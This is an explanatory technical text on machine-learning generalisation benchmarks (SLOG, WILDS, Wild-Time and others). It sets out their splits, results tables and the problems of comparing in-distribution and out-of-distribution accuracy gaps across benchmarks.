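COGS has only three structural cases, so it gives limited evidence of how models handle new structures. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 14 more, including relative clauses in new positions ("The cat that froze smiled"), new kinds of question ("What did Emma say that the cat found?") and clauses nested in the middle of others ("the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased"). SLOG has 32,755 training examples and 17,000 test examples.

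Li and colleagues also addressed some of the complaints about COGS. They added 100 standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training data to show that such phrases are not restricted to objects. These additions also give modifiers low variable numbers. Their scoring ignores the order of the parts of the logical form and the names of the variables.

All models scored above 99% on the in-distribution test. On the structural cases, a transformer trained from scratch averaged 27.1% and the AM parser 70.8%. Ordinary exact match would have lowered the transformer's score only to 24.2%, so strict scoring explains little of its failure. The transformer still got no modified subjects right, despite the added phrases.

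SLOG separates nesting from length better than COGS does. Its training sentences have up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, and its test sentences have either three levels or between 5 and 12. The outputs for three-level sentences are no longer than those seen in training, yet the transformer scored 98.7% on them when the nested parts were prepositional phrases, 55.2% when they were clauses at the end of a sentence, and 0.0% when they were clauses in the middle.

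The model got none of the more deeply nested sentences right when the answer was longer than any in training. When the answer was within the training length, it scored 29.3%, 3.0% and 0.0% on the same three constructions. Length contributes to these failures, as Wu and colleagues found, but it can't be the only cause.

The results for prepositional phrases suggest that one cause is the distance between a verb and the nouns that belong to it.

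| Test sentence | Transformer | AM parser |
|---|---|---|
| "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat" | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish" | 4.5% | 77.9% |
| "A cat on a mat ate a fish" | 0.0% | 57.6% |

In the bottom two sentences, "the mat" comes between the verb and a noun that belongs to it. Like Bruns, Li and colleagues found that models often link the verb to the closest noun. In "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat", "the mat" doesn't separate the verb from its nouns, but the models tended to attach "on the mat" to "a fish". In training, a prepositional phrase usually modifies the noun right after the verb.

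The AM parser scored 0% on questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" because it can only build trees whose links don't cross, and here the link between "what" and "saw" has to cross another. Its built-in structure therefore rules out some generalisations while making others easy. On two other kinds of question, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed.

Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, blames some of the AM parser's errors on its operations, which do not record whether a word's partner is to its left or right. Wei built a parser that does record this, and it scored 75.9% using the same pretrained model, BERT, to represent the words. It was right on 92.8% of subjects with a prepositional phrase, but on only 17.7% of the most deeply nested clauses at the end of a sentence, where the AM parser scored 100%. A larger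 pretrained model raised the overall score to 90.7%, which is high for SLOG, but this model was not trained from scratch. Wei also chose the parser's 26 grammatical categories to cover every construction in the test set, so the model did not have to infer that new categories were needed.

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a system that learns its rules for combining words. The system scored 67.3% overall, but some of its middling scores were averages of complete success and complete failure. For example, it scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns. When Wei divided these questions into ten grammatical patterns, the system got every example of six patterns right and every example of the other four wrong.

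The four failed patterns are all questions about the object of an active verb, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?". Wei attributes the failure to the training data containing no questions. But Li and colleagues describe training questions such as "What did Emma see?", which are also about an object, so that cannot be the reason.

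## WILDS: shifts between real hospitals, cameras, users and regions

Unlike the other four benchmarks, WILDS uses data that already existed. Koh and colleagues worked with experts in fields such as medicine and ecology to choose ten collections of real data in which each example is labelled with its domain. They then split each collection in the way they considered closest to practical use.

### Shifts as changes of weights

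Koh and colleagues describe every shift in WILDS with one formal model. Each domain i has a fixed distribution Pᵢ over inputs and their correct outputs. The training and test distributions are weighted mixtures of these:

training distribution = Σ aᵢPᵢ

test distribution = Σ bᵢPᵢ

The sums run over all domains, and the weights in each sum add up to 1. A shift changes only the weights. In domain generalisation, every test domain has a training weight of zero, while in subpopulation shift, every test domain has a positive training weight.

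The relation between inputs and outputs can also change from one domain to another. In Kenya and Uganda, for example, researchers have used metal roofs in satellite images to tell wealthier households from poorer ones, whose roofs are thatched. In another country, a metal roof may be a sign of poverty.

Camelyon17 tests domain generalisation. It contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth supplies the validation patches, and the fifth supplies the test patches. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

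CivilComments, a case of subpopulation shift, contains about 450,000 online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Each of its 16 groups combines one of eight identities mentioned in a comment (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White) with one of the two labels. All the groups occur in training. The score is the accuracy on the worst group, which is equivalent to testing on that group alone. If the groups didn't separate toxic from non-toxic comments, a model could have equal accuracy for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abusive comments about the other.

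FMoW combines both kinds of shift. A model must classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, but both sets cover the same five world regions. The score is accuracy in the worst region. With standard training (ERM), Koh and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between regions only on the later images.

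| Region | Accuracy on new images from the training years | Accuracy on images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

A test on new years alone, averaged over regions, would have shown a drop of less than 7 points, and a test on regions alone would have placed Africa near the top. The small number of African training images can't be the whole explanation, since there are even fewer from Oceania. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa has a different mix of buildings, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, but that alone would not explain why the model did so well on earlier African images. They also suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions during the period.

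The table describes the other seven datasets. The top four are cases of domain generalisation, and the bottom three are hybrids.

| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo from a camera trap | Camera traps | 203,029 photos from 323 traps |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received | Experimental batches | 125,510 images from 51 batches |
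| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 biochemical tests | Scaffolds (groups of molecules with a similar structure) | 437,929 molecules in 120,084 groups |
| GlobalWheat | Draw a box around each wheat head in a photo of a field | Continents | 6,515 photos from 47 sessions |
| PovertyMap | Estimate the wealth of an area from a satellite image | Countries, with separate scores for urban and rural areas | 19,669 places in 23 African countries |
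| Amazon | Predict a review's number of stars from its text | Reviewers, with a score for those on whom the model does badly | 539,502 reviews |
| Py150 | Predict the next word or symbol in a computer program | Code repositories, with a score for names of classes and methods | 150,000 files from 8,421 repositories |

### Choosing an ID score for comparison

Koh and colleagues argue that ID accuracy should be measured on the test distribution rather than the training distribution, and give GlobalWheat as an example. Its training photos come from Europe and its test photos from North America and Australia. In some regions farmers plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. If the test regions have denser wheat, even a model trained only on photos from those regions will do worse there than in Europe. The usual comparison, between accuracy in Europe and accuracy in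 the test regions, would include this difference in difficulty and overstate the effect of the shift.

Write A(S, T) for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution S and tested on distribution T. The usual gap then has two parts:

A(train, train) − A(train, test) = [A(train, train) − A(test, test)] + [A(test, test) − A(train, test)]

The left bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the right bracket is the effect of training on one distribution and testing on another, which the benchmark should measure. Computing this effect requires A(test, test), but few datasets contain enough labelled test data to train a comparable model. Koh and colleagues therefore distinguish five ways of obtaining an ID score.

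| ID setting | Training data | Evaluation data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Both distributions | Test distribution | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Training distribution | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together | CivilComments, Amazon |
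| Random split | Random part of all the data | Another random part | OGB-MolPCBA |

The test-to-test comparison fully controls for difficulty, because the ID and OOD scores come from the same test examples and the ID model is trained only on data from the test domains. But it would need a training set from those domains as large as the official one, and none of the ten datasets has enough data for that.

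The mixed-to-test comparison also keeps the test examples fixed. In GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test photos into the training set, removed the same number of European photos and evaluated on the remaining test photos. This setting may give too low an ID score, since one model has to fit both distributions, but it also helps show whether a model can do so. If none can, that type of model might be unable to handle the shift.

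The train-to-train setting needs only one model for both scores but does not control for differences in difficulty between the test sets. This matters less in iWildCam, where Koh and colleagues randomly assigned hundreds of cameras to training and test, so neither set should be systematically harder. The average setting compares accuracy on the worst group with overall accuracy. It has the same weakness as train-to-train, because some groups may be harder than others.

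A random split mixes the training and test data and divides them again, so its test examples also differ from the official ones. Koh and colleagues used one for OGB-MolPCBA because every scaffold in its official test set contains just one molecule, so they couldn't move some of a scaffold's molecules into training and keep others for the test. The random test set still includes many scaffolds that are absent from training, so they think this comparison understates the performance gap.

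For five datasets, they report both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison.

| Dataset | Gap, train-to-train | Gap, mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In GlobalWheat, the controlled gap is just over half the usual gap. It also varies greatly between places, at 31.0 points for one set of photos from Arizona and 1.2 points for a set from Saskatoon in Canada.

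The control can also make a gap larger. RxRx1 contains four types of human cell, and models do best on the most common type, which makes up slightly more of the official OOD test set than of the ID test set. This made the OOD test easier and hid part of the shift's effect in the usual comparison.

The Camelyon17 figure of 11.9 percentage points is probably too low, because Koh and colleagues added only one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set, to leave enough for evaluation. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Since even one slide helped so much, the hospital's images can't be too difficult in themselves.

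### The ten gaps

The official results for ERM use the ID settings listed above.

| Dataset | Score | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Accuracy averaged over sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
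| CivilComments | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID figure is average accuracy.

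We can't rank the shifts by these gaps, because the scores measure different things. iWildCam, for example, uses macro F1, which gives every species equal weight. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photos that the model identifies with the share of the model's guesses for that species that are correct. Koh and colleagues chose this score because endangered animals are rare, while about a third of the photos contain no animal. On the same photos, macro F1 fell by 16 points, but average accuracy, which gives rare species little weight, fell by only 4, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

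Chance explains about 6.5 of the 18.1 points in the Amazon gap. The test set has 75 reviews from each reviewer, so accuracy would vary between reviewers even if the model were equally good on all of them. Koh and colleagues calculate that this variation alone would give the 10th-percentile reviewer an accuracy of 65.4%. Testing on new reviewers adds little to the gap. The model scored 57.3% at the 10th percentile of reviewers it had seen in training, only 3.5 points more than for new ones. Most of the gap comes from differences between reviewers, which may include how clearly the text of their reviews indicates the star rating.

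In Camelyon17, the gap depends heavily on the hospital. The same models averaged 84.9% accuracy at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where the standard deviation over ten seeds was 6.4 points. The comparison favours the fourth hospital, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy there was highest. A test on one new hospital is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do at the next one.

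An OOD score also depends on what the rules allow. In an earlier competition with the original RxRx1 data, the best entrants classified almost all images from new batches correctly, whereas ERM scores 29.9% in WILDS. The competitors had images with six colour channels instead of three and used larger networks. They also exploited the known labels of some control samples and the fact that most treatments occur exactly once in each experiment. Koh and colleagues ask developers not to exploit the layout of the experiments in this way, because doing so does not make a model better at recognising cells from a new batch.

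### Datasets that did not qualify

All ten datasets show a performance gap because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. WILDS therefore can't show how often real shifts reduce performance, or how large the typical drop is. The datasets they rejected give some idea of what the benchmark leaves out.

Koh and colleagues trained models to recognise which kinds of object were present in BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and found no substantial drop in performance for new users, places, times or weather. Other researchers had found drops on the same data for harder tasks, such as locating the objects. Koh and colleagues also found only modest drops for many of the shifts between product categories and time periods in Amazon reviews, and between users and time periods in Yelp reviews. A shift that looks important to a person may therefore hardly affect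 a model, and the effect can depend on the task.

Another rejected dataset records where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. Models did worse on new cell types, but no model could fit all the cell types even when trained on all of them. Some cell types were also much harder than others. Koh and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the shift from these other problems.

The WILDS paper also studied records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict whether the person had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places, but training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Accuracy was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops and so had plenty of training data. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy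 of making these stops as discriminatory, suspect that biased policing made the data for these groups noisier.

The police data raise doubt about whether distribution shift causes the performance gaps in CivilComments and Amazon. Comparing the worst group with the average would have shown a large gap in the police data too, even though changing the training data did not reduce it. Koh and colleagues have only that comparison for CivilComments and Amazon, because most groups and reviewers supply too few examples to train a separate model. They acknowledge that some of the gap may come from noisy labels, for example if people disagree more about whether comments on a certain group are toxic.

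### Training methods that use the domain labels

ERM ignores the domain labels. Koh and colleagues tested three methods that use them.

CORAL and IRM add a penalty, so that training minimises

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. Both penalties concern the features, the numbers that the network computes in its last layer before the prediction.

CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. If slides from one hospital are darker and the features reflect this, the features' averages will differ between hospitals. The penalty pushes the network towards features that do not indicate which hospital a slide came from.

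IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Suppose grass in the background usually appears with impalas at one camera and cows at another. A classifier that relies on the background would need different weights for the two cameras, so the penalty discourages the network from representing the background. An animal's shape indicates the same species at both cameras, so it incurs no such penalty.

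Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in whichever training domain currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss, and adds no penalty. This suits subpopulation shift, where the worst group in the test also occurs in training. For a new hospital, it can at most help indirectly, by making the model do well at all the training hospitals.

The table gives OOD results for all three.

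| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
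| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The methods beat ERM only on CivilComments, apart from a small gain for CORAL on iWildCam. Koh and colleagues tried several values of the penalty weight λ for CORAL and IRM, and the smallest usually gave the best validation results, so both methods worked best when they differed least from ERM.

Some of the failures have specific causes. In OGB-MolPCBA, a training scaffold contains fewer than eight molecules on average, too few to estimate a domain's features well. CORAL and IRM reached only 20.0 and 15.9 on the training data, compared with 36.1 for ERM, so they had not learned the original task well. In RxRx1, the domains contain different types of cell, and a method that treats all domains alike may remove differences that matter biologically. Koh and colleagues also point out that CORAL was designed for cases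 where unlabelled test data are available, and Group DRO for subpopulation shift.

The methods' special features contributed little to the success on CivilComments. Toxic comments are a minority, and ERM tends to miss them. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using identity information. It scored 69.2% on the worst group, against 70.0% for Group DRO, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Their versions of CORAL and IRM also balanced the training groups, and did no better than balancing those groups without a penalty, which gave 66.2%.

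Average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.2% with ERM to about 90% with the balanced model or Group DRO. The latter two still had a gap of about 20 points between the average and the worst group. For Group DRO, Koh and colleagues divided the training comments by toxicity and by whether they mentioned a Black identity. This slightly improved accuracy on comments mentioning a Black identity but reduced it on some others, such as harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people.

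### Adding unlabelled data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, because a new hospital can usually supply plenty of slides long before a pathologist has labelled them. The update, WILDS 2.0, adds none to Py150, where the label is the next word in a program and so is always present in the data. It also leaves out RxRx1, because unlabelled data are not typically available for that task. The labelled data and evaluation metrics are the same as in the original.

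Depending on the dataset, the unlabelled examples come from the training domains, the validation domains, the test domains or additional ones. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used examples from the test domains when these were available. These examples are not in the test set, but the model has still been trained on unlabelled data from the hospital where it is tested.

"Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation" tested three families of methods. Domain-invariant methods, including CORAL, make the features of labelled and unlabelled examples alike. In self-training, a model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and then learns from its own predictions. Self-supervised methods first train the network on an artificial task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, and then train it on the labelled data.

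For image classification and PovertyMap, Sagawa and colleagues also used data augmentation with every method, including ERM, such as randomly changing the colours of the training images or covering parts of them. The table compares ERM with the best method that used unlabelled data. For four datasets, they also had the correct labels for the extra examples, so they could train ERM on those examples too.

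| Dataset | ERM | Best method with unlabelled data | ERM with the extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 | not available |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 | not available |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | 49.3 | not available |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 | not available |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

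Unlabelled data clearly helped only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, the best method was SwAV, which trains a network to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster. Its in-distribution accuracy was 92.3%, and its out-of-distribution accuracy was almost as high. On FMoW, the best method was Noisy Student, in which a fully trained model labels the unlabelled images and a second model learns to predict those labels from altered versions of the images.

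On Camelyon17, more than half of the improvement came from augmentation alone, which raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without unlabelled data. Random colour changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, so the researchers had in effect specified which differences the model should ignore. The equivariant networks for SCAN depended on similar help, since their designers specified which words are interchangeable. For molecules and text, researchers have less developed ways of altering an example without changing its correct label. In GlobalWheat, cropping a photo may remove some of the wheat heads the model should find.

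To check that the poor results did not come from bugs in their code, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, an older benchmark in which a model trains on photographs and has to recognise sketches. All of them except CORAL did better than ERM. FixMatch, a self-training method, did very well on DomainNet but scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, far below ERM. FixMatch trains on its own predictions from the start, whereas Noisy Student uses labels from a model that has already finished training. Early mistakes may therefore do more harm in FixMatch.

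The right-hand column shows how much the missing labels matter. In FMoW, correct labels for images from the test years raised accuracy in the worst region by 24 points, while the best method without those labels raised it by 3. The images therefore contain useful information that these methods did not extract. In the two text datasets, the extra labels added less than 3 points, though CivilComments had more than a million additional comments. More data of the same kind would probably not solve the problem for the worst-served groups.

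### Gradual change over time

FMoW is the only WILDS dataset with a deliberate shift in time, and it has a single break between old and new images. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for gradual changes. They kept the mixture model but replaced domains with points in time. Neighbouring points may have the same distribution, so there need not be a clear boundary between domains.

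| Dataset | Task | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Classify American high-school portraits as male or female | 1930–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Identify land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 |
| MIMIC-IV | Predict from hospital records whether a patient will die in hospital, or return within 15 days | 2008–2019 |
| HuffPost | Assign a news headline to a category | 2012–2018 |
| arXiv | Assign a research preprint to a field from its title | 2007–2022 |

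Some of these shifts change the inputs, such as changing hairstyles and clothes in school portraits. Others change the correct answer. A preprint about attacks on neural networks once probably belonged to computer security, but more and more such work later appeared under machine learning, so a model trained on old titles would give an outdated answer.

Yao and colleagues propose two tests. In the simpler one, a model trains on everything up to a certain date, and the score is its average accuracy over later periods or its accuracy in the worst of them. For Yearbook the cutoff is 1970, so a model has to classify portraits taken up to four decades after its training data end. In the other test, the developers update the model at every point in time and evaluate it on the next few periods, which is closer to how companies maintain a model in use.

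To divide such data into the domains that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO require, Yao and colleagues treated every run of L consecutive periods as one domain. T periods therefore give T − L + 1 overlapping domains, so ten years of data with three-year windows give eight. The researchers also tested methods from continual learning, which studies how a model can learn from a stream of new data without forgetting what it learned earlier.

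Under both kinds of test, performance fell by an average of 20% from ID to OOD data, and none of the 13 methods closed the gap. Invariant, self-supervised and continual learning did not substantially outperform ERM. Yao and colleagues used the WILDS rule of accepting only datasets with a large drop, so the 20% is not an estimate of how quickly models go out of date in general.

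## Whether the accuracy gaps measure the same thing

In the original experiments, a transformer lost 61 points on COGS's new sentences, and the standard network for Camelyon17 in WILDS lost 23 points at a new hospital. These gaps don't show that the new sentences were the bigger shift, because the two scores are based on different definitions of a correct answer and the in-distribution scores come from different kinds of comparison. The table compares the five benchmarks and gives the gaps for standard networks in the original papers.

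| Benchmark | Source of data | What the test holds out | Same rule fixes the answer in training and test | Score | Usual ID comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Small artificial grammar | Uses of a verb, long action sequences | Yes | Exact match | Random split | 10 to 99 points |
| CFQ | Grammar and facts from a database | Combinations of rules | Yes | Exact match | Random split | 79 to 83 points |
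| gSCAN | Artificial commands in generated grids | Objects, directions, adverbs, long routes | Yes, given the grid | Exact match | New examples from the training distribution | 5 to 98 points |
| COGS | Grammar for a part of English | Roles of words, sentence structures | Yes | Exact match | New examples from the training distribution | 61 to 83 points |
| WILDS | Existing real data | Domains, or the groups on which a model does worst | Not guaranteed | Differs by dataset | Differs by dataset | 7 to 36 points (0.15 for a correlation) |

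The gaps for SCAN and gSCAN vary so much between splits that an average would mostly reflect which splits the designers chose to include. The CFQ and COGS figures are already averages of this kind, over three splits for CFQ and 21 cases for COGS.

### Harder test examples

In the WILDS paper, Koh and colleagues recommend measuring in-distribution accuracy on the test distribution, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the gap. None of the other four benchmarks does this. SCAN and CFQ use what Koh and colleagues call random splits, while gSCAN and COGS use what they call train-to-train comparisons.

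A mixed-to-test run would move some of the held-out examples into the training set and test the model on the rest. SCAN's random split already comes close, because its training set contains examples of everything the other splits withhold. The longer commands with "jump" make up 37% of all commands, and the best network got only 0.2% of the random test commands wrong. Even if all its errors had been on longer "jump" commands, it would have got about 99.5% of those right (0.2 / 0.37 ≈ 0.5). These commands are therefore easy for a network that has seen others like them, and almost the whole 99-point gap comes from withholding them. The length split's test commands make up 19% of all commands, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of at least 99% on them.

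For CFQ, this reasoning gives a weaker result. The test set of an MCD split is about 5% of the whole dataset, and the transformer got 1.5% of the questions in the random split wrong. If all those errors had been on questions from the MCD test set, the transformer would have got 70% of such questions right, compared with 17.9% when it trained on the MCD splits. So at least 52 of the 81 points come from the shift, and probably many more, since the errors are unlikely to fall only on those questions. About 600 of the 12,000 questions in a random test set should also belong to a given MCD test set, so researchers could estimate the true figure by scoring the existing network on those 600.

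Ruis and colleagues provide a partial control for split F of gSCAN, which tests pushing a square of size 3. In the random split, the baseline got 96.64% of "push" commands right, compared with 97.69% of all commands. The gap on F is therefore 4.1 points when measured against other "push" commands, rather than the 5.2 points measured against all commands. For split D, which tests targets to the south-west, a natural control would be targets to the north-west. These need as many actions as south-west targets at the same distance, and the baseline could hardly have scored 97.69% overall if it often failed on them, so longer routes can't explain its 0% on D.

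The experiment with GECA, the data augmentation method, was almost a mixed-to-test run for split C, because it made red squares the target in many training examples. If we take GECA's 78.77% on C as the ID score, the gap is 55 points instead of 74. The 55-point gap is probably too small, because GECA also added faulty examples. A proper mixed-to-test run would add correct examples of red squares, south-west targets and long routes. The long routes would show whether the baseline can learn to write such long sequences at all.

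The choice of control matters most for COGS. Kim and Linzen looked separately at in-distribution test sentences whose logical forms have more than 95 tokens. The LSTM got 68% of these right and the transformer 13%.

| Model | All ID sentences | ID outputs above 95 tokens | Deeper nesting of prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 68% | 2% |
| Transformer | 96% | 13% | about 0% |

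When the gap is measured against accuracy on long in-distribution outputs, it falls from 97 to 66 points for the LSTM and from 96 to 13 for the transformer. The transformer was already failing on most long outputs before the nesting became deeper. It scored only 13% on them, so it couldn't lose more than 13 points, and its small gap isn't evidence that it copes well with deeper nesting. The lengths are also imperfectly matched, since the longest training output has 153 tokens and the correct outputs in the generalisation set have up to 480.

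Some COGS test sentences may be hard for people too. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people understand three to five levels of nesting, while their test goes up to 12. But the LSTM scored only 3% on sentences with three to five levels, so leaving out the deeper ones would hardly change the result.

A mixed-to-test run on COGS would put some of the deeply nested sentences into the training set. If a transformer still failed on the others, the test would be measuring difficulty with long or complex outputs rather than with generalisation. Koh and colleagues ran this check wherever they had enough data, and found that models trained on a mixture could do well on both distributions. The run would probably add less for the lexical cases in COGS, such as "hedgehog" as an object, because most of those sentences are of ordinary length and have familiar structures.

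*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) addresses the same problem in image recognition by using a trained model to give each test image a confusion score. The OOD images had higher scores on average, which the study concludes is a major source of the drop in accuracy. However, the score depends on what the model learned from its training data, so an image may count as difficult only because it is unfamiliar. A mixed-to-test comparison avoids this problem by measuring difficulty after the model has trained on similar examples.

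### Long outputs under exact match

A model makes one decision per image in Camelyon17, but in COGS it writes dozens of tokens, and exact match counts the output as wrong if any token is wrong. With 99% accuracy per token and independent errors, a model gets 67% of 40-token outputs right and 22% of 150-token outputs (0.99⁴⁰ and 0.99¹⁵⁰).

This calculation explains less of the gap in COGS, because the models started from almost perfect ID scores. Their correct outputs in the ID test averaged 43 tokens. An LSTM that gets 99% of outputs of this length right makes about one error in 4,300 tokens. At that rate it would get 89% of 480-token outputs right, yet it got almost none of the deeply nested sentences right.

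The transformer's errors don't fit the formula even in the ID test. Given its overall score of 96%, the formula predicts about 90% on outputs somewhat longer than 95 tokens, but the transformer scored 13%. Its error rate per token must therefore rise steeply with length. The training data may have included too few long outputs, or the model may fail to track its position in the sentence. Correcting an accuracy gap for length with a fixed error rate would miss most of this effect.

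Exact match also makes it hard to compare a gap in COGS with one in WILDS. If errors were independent, a score of 96% over 43 tokens would correspond to 99.9% accuracy per token, and a score of 35% to 97.6%. The transformer's 61-point gap could therefore come from a loss of little more than 2 points per token. Its errors were actually concentrated in certain cases, so this calculation only illustrates how much the unit matters. Camelyon17's 23-point gap can't be compared directly with the 61-point gap in COGS, because the two count different kinds of mistakes.

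### Points, proportions and error rates

Researchers can also compare the same two accuracies in different ways. The relative drop is the gap divided by ID accuracy, and the ratio of error rates is the OOD error rate divided by the ID error rate. Which of two shifts looks worse can depend on the measure, as it does for gSCAN's split F and RxRx1, the WILDS dataset of cell images.

| Measure | gSCAN, split F | RxRx1 |
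|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 97.69% | 39.8% |
| OOD accuracy | 92.52% | 29.9% |
| Gap | 5.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Relative drop | 5% | 25% |
| Ratio of error rates | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The shift in RxRx1 looks worse than the one in gSCAN by the accuracy gap and much worse by the relative drop, but gSCAN's looks worse by the ratio of OOD to ID error rates. The maximum possible ratio depends on ID accuracy. The RxRx1 model already gets 60% of ID images wrong, so its ratio could not exceed 1.7 even if it got every OOD image wrong. On gSCAN's split F, complete failure would give a ratio of 43.

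The gaps are also hard to compare because guessing would get about half of Camelyon17's patches right but almost none of COGS's logical forms. On Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, a relative drop of 25%. Counting only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, it fell from 43.2 to 20.3 points, a relative drop of 53%. That is much closer to the transformer's 64% relative drop on COGS.

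For a hospital, the error rate is probably the most useful figure. On Camelyon17 it rose from 6.8% ID to 29.7% OOD, so the model made more than four times as many mistakes. For judging whether a network has learned a rule, OOD accuracy alone is nearly as informative as any of these comparisons, because ID accuracy on the generated benchmarks is almost always close to 100%.

### Agreement between benchmarks

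If the compositional benchmarks measured the same ability, a model that beats another on one of them should usually beat it on the rest. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. In GeoQuery and Spider, a model has to turn questions written by people into database queries. The six models were a transformer and two LSTMs trained from scratch, the pretrained networks T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a model designed for composition.

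They measured the agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the two splits put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average scores on COGS and on SCAN's first MCD split give an example.

| Model | COGS, OOD | SCAN, MCD1 |
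|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 24.6% |
| BART | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Transformer | 56.1% | 1.1% |
| LSTM | 21.3% | 5.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Six models form 15 pairs, of which 7 are in the same order in both columns and 8 are in opposite orders, so τ is (7 − 8) / 15, or about −0.07. T5 is best on both, but BART is second on COGS and last on SCAN.

Over all 153 pairs of splits, Sun and colleagues found an average τ of 0.22. If there are no ties, this means that two splits put about 61% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Random variation between training runs explains part of the disagreement, but most of it has other causes, because runs with different seeds on the same split had an average τ of 0.76, which corresponds to the same order for 88% of pairs.

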